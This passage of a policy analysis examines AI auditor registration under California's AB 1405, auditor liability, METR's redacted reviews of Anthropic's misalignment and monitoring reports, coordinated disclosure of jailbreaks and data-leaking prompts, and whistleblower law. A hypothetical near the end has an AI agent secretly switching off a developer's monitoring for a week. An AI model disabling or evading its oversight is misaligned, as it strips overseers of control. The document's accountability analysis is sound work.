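The law is a licensing scheme in form, because unregistered work becomes illegal, but it sets no exam or minimum experience. An auditor pays an annual fee and provides contact details, a list of the laws it audits under, any accreditations, a description of its services and its standard procedures. The state must tell the public that registration is not an endorsement.

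The stricter rules apply once the auditor is at work. A registered auditor must:

- use widely recognized industry standards where suitable ones exist;
- assign a team with the necessary expertise;
- refuse an audit if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence;
- not evaluate systems or controls that it helped to design or run;
- give the audited company a report that explains the results and any important gaps in evidence or access;
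- keep its reports and supporting evidence for at least 10 years.

Anyone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit within the past 12 months cannot work on the audit. Auditors also cannot seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the law would have banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterward, but the final law lets them start the day after the audit ends. An auditor who hopes for a job offer still has a reason to be lenient.

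Licensed accounting firms can meet the rules on independence and reports by following their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that a firm has broken the law, California's accountancy board investigates.

| | PCAOB | IVOs under SB 813 | Registered auditors under AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Firms that audit companies listed in the US | Nobody | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit |
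| How the body checks auditors' work | Regular inspections | An annual report on methods and independence | Investigations after complaints |
| Main penalties | Fines, suspension and bans | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |

Under AB 1405, the agency may investigate an auditor after someone reports a violation. Before removing the auditor, it must give notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

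Relying on complaints could be a serious weakness. The law requires the auditor to give its report only to the audited company, which has little reason to complain about a lenient one. The auditor's employees might know that colleagues skipped a test, and the law protects them if they report it. Injured users might never see the report. New York City received very few complaints about its hiring audits, so California may find few bad audits through complaints.

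### Whether the register covers uninvited researchers

If a university lab tests a chatbot's salary advice without the company's permission and publishes the results, two definitions in AB 1405 determine whether it must register.

The first definition is of a covered AI audit, which is an audit of "internal controls, processes, or systems" that are implemented for an AI system and are necessary for compliance with state law. The lab's study is probably not a covered audit, because it measures the chatbot's answers rather than the company's controls. The same is true of a journalist's study that tests the chatbot and publishes the answers.

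California requires companies that operate companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If the lab poses as such a user to test whether the protocol works, the test is harder to classify, because the lab is arguably assessing a process that state law requires. The ban applies to any "person", and the law has no exception for universities or the press.

The second definition gives the lab a good defense. An AI auditor is someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party", and only AI auditors can register. A lab working for itself does not fit that definition, so if the ban covered its study anyway, the lab would need a registration it could not get. The law also requires the auditor to give the company its report, which implies that the auditor has a client or at least a cooperative company. A court would probably conclude that the law does not apply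 to the lab or the journalist, especially because a ban on their work would raise free speech problems.

If a consumer group pays the lab to check whether the protocol complies with state law, the lab would be working on behalf of a third party and might have to register, even though the chatbot company never invited it. A freelance tester hired by a newspaper might have to register for the same reason.

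An earlier version set standards for auditing under state statutes, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That version was clearer about uninvited tests, since no statute calls for them. The final definition also covers voluntary audits, so an auditor can't escape the rules just because the company chose to hire it, but this broader scope creates the uncertainty about outside tests.

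The risk of punishment for an unregistered person seems low, because the law provides for removal and referral of registered auditors but sets no specific penalty for people who are not registered. A company could still cite the ban in a threatening letter. Before 2029, the agency could use its power to adopt regulations to specify that the ban does not cover tests of public products done without the company's cooperation.

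### When an auditor should pay for a bad audit

Four trade associations, including the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, want auditors to face more than removal from a register. They told California legislators that auditors should face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence. Neither new law specifies when an injured person can sue an auditor, so that will depend mostly on existing law.

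For a century, courts have had to decide whether third parties who rely on a financial audit can sue the auditor. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), an accounting firm had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent. A lender relied on the certification and lost money. New York's highest court held that the lender could not sue for negligence because it was not the accountants' client. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." But the court allowed the lender to pursue a fraud claim, which could succeed if the accountants had certified the figures without genuinely believing them.

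California's Supreme Court took a somewhat broader view in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), after investors lost money in the computer maker Osborne. Generally, only the client can sue an auditor for a careless audit. Other people can sue over a careless misstatement in the report if the auditor knew the report was meant to influence them. An auditor who lies is liable to a wider group, including people who could reasonably be expected to rely on the lie.

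Suppose an auditor carelessly reports that an AI system for checking drug doses is reliable. If the auditor prepared the report for a particular hospital, the hospital might be able to recover its losses under the *Bily* rule. A second hospital that found the report online probably could not, unless the auditor had lied.

These cases concerned financial losses, so injured patients would have a different argument. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California appeals court let a shopper sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. The publisher had encouraged people to trust the shoes, though it had not made or sold them. A patient could make a similar claim against an auditor whose public seal had helped sell the system, but the claim would be harder to make if neither the patient nor the doctor had seen the seal.

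Under US federal law, financial auditors who certify figures for a new share offering can be liable to investors if the figures are materially wrong, unless they show that they investigated reasonably. Most other federal securities fraud claims require proof that the auditor meant to deceive or, in many courts, was reckless. Since 1995, auditors in those cases have generally had to pay only their own share of the loss unless they knowingly broke the law.

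These rules suggest a reasonable approach for AI auditors. An auditor that deliberately lies should be liable to anyone it could expect to rely on the lie, while a careless auditor should be liable to the intended readers of its report and to people its carelessness exposes to physical harm. Limiting a careless auditor's liability to its share of the damage would address Brundage and colleagues' concern that auditors could face liability far beyond their fees. Requiring auditors to carry insurance would make victims more likely to be paid.

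Claims by the audited company are the most difficult. A company should be able to recover its fee, and perhaps more, if its auditor skipped the agreed tests. But a company that lost sales after a critical report could also claim that the auditor was negligent. A law could require the company to show that the auditor broke a published professional standard, and could bar claims for sales lost because of accurate findings. Courts could then use an oversight board's standards to identify careless auditors, and auditors who met those standards would be protected.

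### Community groups and journalists

The strongest evidence for outside AI audits comes from unlicensed auditors. *AI auditing* (2024) explains that auditors without a contract choose which systems to study based on the concerns of the people they represent. A tenants' group might test tenant-screening software because its members keep getting turned down for apartments, while a licensed firm would wait for a client. Registration fees and written procedures would be a minor expense for the firm but could stop a small group from running the test.

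Raji and colleagues would open certification to public interest groups, law firms and journalists. They argue that if only academics get access, research may favor questions that are new to scholars over those that matter to affected communities. Wider eligibility would help, but a board might still reject an advocacy group if it treated the group's known views as a conflict of interest. The board could instead require such groups to disclose their views and funding, and judge them on their methods.

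Supporters of licensing fairly worry that an outsider could try many measures and publish only the one that makes a product look bad. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues in response that other researchers could quickly check the claimed harm. This is a good answer when the product is public and the researcher shares the prompts and data, but a weaker one when the company has changed the model since the test or the finding rests on confidential records.

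Whether auditors need approval should depend on what they want to do. Auditors who will see model weights or private conversations should have to show that they can protect that data, and those whose reports satisfy a legal duty should have to meet professional standards. Testing a public product and publishing the results should not require accreditation or a license.

Community groups would still need a way to investigate what they cannot see from outside. Brundage and colleagues would allow people without accreditation to join an accredited auditor's team. Community groups could take part this way, but the accredited auditor might then decide what to investigate. A public fund could pay for their training and secure storage so that they could qualify to lead audits themselves.

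## Publishing audit findings and protecting those who report them

An auditor who sees a company's confidential records usually must promise to keep them secret. That promise can also cover the audit's findings, so a law that lets auditors examine a system does not necessarily let them tell anyone what is wrong with it. For example, a contracted auditor might find a memo proving that a company knew its chatbot gave biased salary advice, but be barred from disclosing it.

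### How companies hold findings back

The simplest way for a company to stop an auditor from publishing findings is a nondisclosure agreement, like the one Anthropic requires for its jailbreak bounty. The agreement can be broad enough to cover the auditor's conclusions, and an auditor who breaks it risks being sued for breach of contract even if everything in the report is true.

Many agreements also let the company read a report before publication. This helps auditors correct mistakes, but the company may also be able to control what is published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it.

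METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could not veto the report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. But they could redact or anonymize their non-public information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without public explanation at any time before it approved the use of its information. Readers therefore cannot tell from the list of participants whether another company joined and then withdrew.

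An auditor may also limit what it publishes to keep its access. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out a weak claim is good practice, but avoiding comparisons is harder to justify because customers and regulators need to know which company has the worst safeguards.

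### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that METR later received.

Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

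Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still concluded that the risk was low, but the examples matter for future models because, if limited capability is the main protection, monitoring becomes more important as models improve. The public could learn what the reviewers thought but could not examine the examples to judge how much weaker the monitoring was.

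Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything from the review. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions. This is a good sign, but published reviews cannot show how often companies use a veto, because vetoed reviews are never published. Reviewers who know about a veto may also soften a draft before the company sees it.

The terms were better in November for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but readers saw less of the evidence. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR partly made up for this with a table of the important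 evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Only someone who had read both versions could point out that the public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out most of its uncertainty.

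METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, a difference that could affect a safety decision.

A company can also change its report after an auditor criticizes it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, it found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR (2026) kept the mistakes on record by publishing its original review alongside one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and it recommended that readers use the original.

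On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis. Giving up the veto is an improvement, but the November redactions show that a company can let an auditor publish its conclusions while withholding much of the support for them.

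Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that keeping evidence private is a particular problem for research on losing control of AI, because the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk. A financial auditor can apply a known standard to private accounts, but an AI auditor often has to rely on judgment. Other researchers cannot improve on that judgment if they never see the evidence behind it.

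### Reporting a flaw that several companies share

Uninvited researchers usually report one flaw at a time. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind compared this work with penetration testing, in which experts try to break into computer systems to find their weaknesses. Penetration testers have rules about whom to tell and when, but Carlini said AI researchers have no equivalent. He said it is unclear whom to notify when a flaw affects both a model's developer and every business that has built a product on the model.

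*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, proposes a system for reporting AI flaws, based on the one used in software security. Researchers would describe flaws in a standard report and follow rules of engagement, which limit how they can test. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and offer researchers a legal safe harbor. A shared coordination system would send each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

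Suppose a researcher finds that an odd prompt makes a chatbot output real people's phone numbers from its training data. The prompt also works on another developer's model and on a bank's customer service assistant, which uses the first developer's model. Under sensible rules of engagement, the researcher would send the prompt only as many times as needed to show that it works, and would not call or keep the numbers.

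The report should give the model versions, the dates, the exact prompt and how often it worked. The success rate matters because models can answer the same prompt differently each time. If the prompt works once in 50 attempts, a developer who tries it twice will probably see nothing and may dismiss the report.

If the researcher told only the first developer, the bank might never hear about the flaw. The developer might also fix its model after three weeks and announce the fix, which would alert attackers while the other developer's model was still vulnerable. With coordinated disclosure, the process could work as follows:

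1. The researcher sends the report to a coordinator, who checks that the prompt works.
2. The coordinator sends it to both developers and the bank on the same day, and asks other developers to test their own models.
3. Everyone agrees on a publication date, perhaps 90 days away.
4. If a developer denies that the behavior is a flaw, an independent person decides. Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face included an adjudication process in a similar proposal at the workshop.
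5. On the agreed date, the researcher publishes the finding and says which companies have fixed it. If some have not, the researcher leaves out the exact prompt.

This would be slower than emailing one company, and each extra recipient could leak the report. The coordinator could reduce that risk by sending other developers a general description first, and the prompt only if they needed it.

The researcher would also need protection from every company involved, since a promise from the first developer would not stop the bank from suing.

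### When delay is justified

A short delay makes sense for the phone number flaw, because publishing the prompt immediately would help people exploit the flaw before the companies could respond. The case for withholding the prompt is even stronger for a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon. The researcher could report that the jailbreak exists and keep the working prompt private indefinitely.

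Delaying publication also has drawbacks. Attackers may already know about the flaw, and users who hear about it can protect themselves, for example by not giving a chatbot private information. Delay does little to fix a downloadable model, because its developer cannot repair the copies on other people's computers, though businesses that run the model could use the time to add filters.

A study showing that a chatbot suggests lower salaries to Hispanic applicants gives attackers almost nothing to exploit. The company may deserve a few days to check the method, but delaying publication by 90 days would mostly mean more applicants get bad advice.

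Anthropic gave a different reason for its November redactions, telling METR that they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a legitimate safety reason if faster AI development is dangerous. But a company also has a commercial reason to keep such information from competitors, and readers cannot tell which reason mattered more. There is also no fix that would make the information safe to release.

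Someone who has seen the full report should check whether each redaction is necessary. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. An independent arbitrator or regulator could do the same kind of check and have the power to order publication. The company could also be required to review old redactions every six months, since a research secret may lose its value once competitors make the same discovery.

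### Registries, regulators and deadlines

A public registry could list every audit when it begins, with its auditor, scope, publication terms and report due date. If a company withdrew or blocked the report, the entry would show that the audit had ended without one. The registry would cost little and reveal little confidential information, but readers would still not know what the auditor had found.

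A registry could also discourage companies from volunteering for audits. METR included the silent exit in its pilot partly because it needed the companies' cooperation. The registry would therefore work best for audits that the law requires, since a company could not avoid the listing by refusing to take part.

Another option is to send the full report to a regulator and a summary to the public. European regulators already receive full audit reports on large platforms, while Illinois lets the developer redact the state's copy. A regulator with the full report could act on a danger that is unsafe to publicize. But it would need enough expertise to understand the report, and it could ignore a politically awkward finding.

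The auditor should write the public summary. Anthropic's statement about a factor of two shows that a company's summary can be defensible but incomplete. The auditor could give the company a week to identify errors and secrets in the summary, then publish it with a note about any disagreement.

A publication deadline, like the 30-business-day limit in the EU's code of practice, would stop a company from delaying indefinitely while it works on a fix. A fixed deadline suits a software flaw with a clear repair. Weak monitoring might take a year to improve, so the auditor could report the weakness at the deadline but omit details that would help someone evade the monitoring.

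These measures solve different problems, so a law could use all of them. The registry would show the public that an audit existed, the regulator would receive the evidence, and the deadline would limit how long the public had to wait. None of them would help an auditor whom a company punishes for reporting a danger early.

### Whom whistleblower laws protect

Whistleblower laws usually protect workers from punishment by their employers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, protects a developer's employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general or federal authorities about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. Neither this protection nor the retaliation ban in the Illinois act covers outside auditors.

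Congress is considering broader protection. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They would have to act in good faith but not prove that anyone had broken the law, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. A worker who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, which listed the bill as still before a Senate committee in June 2026.

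The bill's definition of "employer" limits how much it would help auditors. In the text on the U.S. Congress website, an employer is someone who pays the covered individual for work. A consultant whom a developer pays directly would be protected from that developer, but an audit firm's employee would not, because the firm pays them.

| Who reports the danger | California SB 53 | Illinois | Federal bill |
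|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own safety staff | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| A consultant whom the developer pays directly | Not protected | Probably not protected | Protected from the developer |
| An audit firm's employee | Not protected | Possibly protected from the firm, but not from the developer | Protected from the firm, but probably not from the developer |
| The audit firm | Not protected | Not protected | Probably not protected, because the bill covers individuals |
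| An uninvited researcher | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, so its staff would probably be in the same position as an audit firm's employees. Even if a court treated free use of a developer's models as payment, that payment would go to METR and not to the individual evaluators. Refusing payment makes METR more independent, but could leave its staff with less legal protection than a paid consultant has.

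### An auditor who finds a hidden danger

Suppose an audit firm discovers that an AI agent switched off part of a developer's monitoring system for a week and nobody noticed. The developer refuses to tell the authorities, redacts the finding and reminds the firm of its nondisclosure agreement. One of the firm's employees wants to tell the state attorney general.

If the federal bill became law, it could stop the audit firm from firing the employee over the report. The developer could still hire a different auditor next year, and the firm would have no clear claim against the developer, so the firm's managers might pressure the employee to stay quiet. If the developer had hired the employee directly as a consultant, the bill would bar the developer from ending the contract or blacklisting the consultant in retaliation.

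The employee already has one useful protection under a 2016 federal law, now 18 USC 1833(b). It gives individuals immunity under trade secret law, whoever employs them, when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not expressly cover a claim for breach of the nondisclosure agreement. It also would not apply if the employee thought the developer's conduct was dangerous but legal, or if they gave the secret to a journalist.

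AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, wants to strengthen the federal bill. Its proposals include a ban on confidentiality agreements that impede protected reports, modeled on a Securities and Exchange Commission rule, and court orders to stop retaliation while a case is under way. These changes would help audit firms only if Congress also extended the bill to cover auditors and their staff, regardless of who pays them. Congress could then bar a developer from suing or replacing an audit firm because one of the firm's employees had made a protected report. The developer could still replace the firm by proving that it would have done so without the report, which would keep a bad auditor from using a report to save its contract.

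AIWI would also protect public disclosure if official channels had failed or were futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. In the monitoring case, the employee would normally have to give the attorney general time to act before going to a journalist. If the agent was still evading the monitoring and could cause serious harm within days, the employee could warn the public immediately but should leave out details that would help others disable the system.
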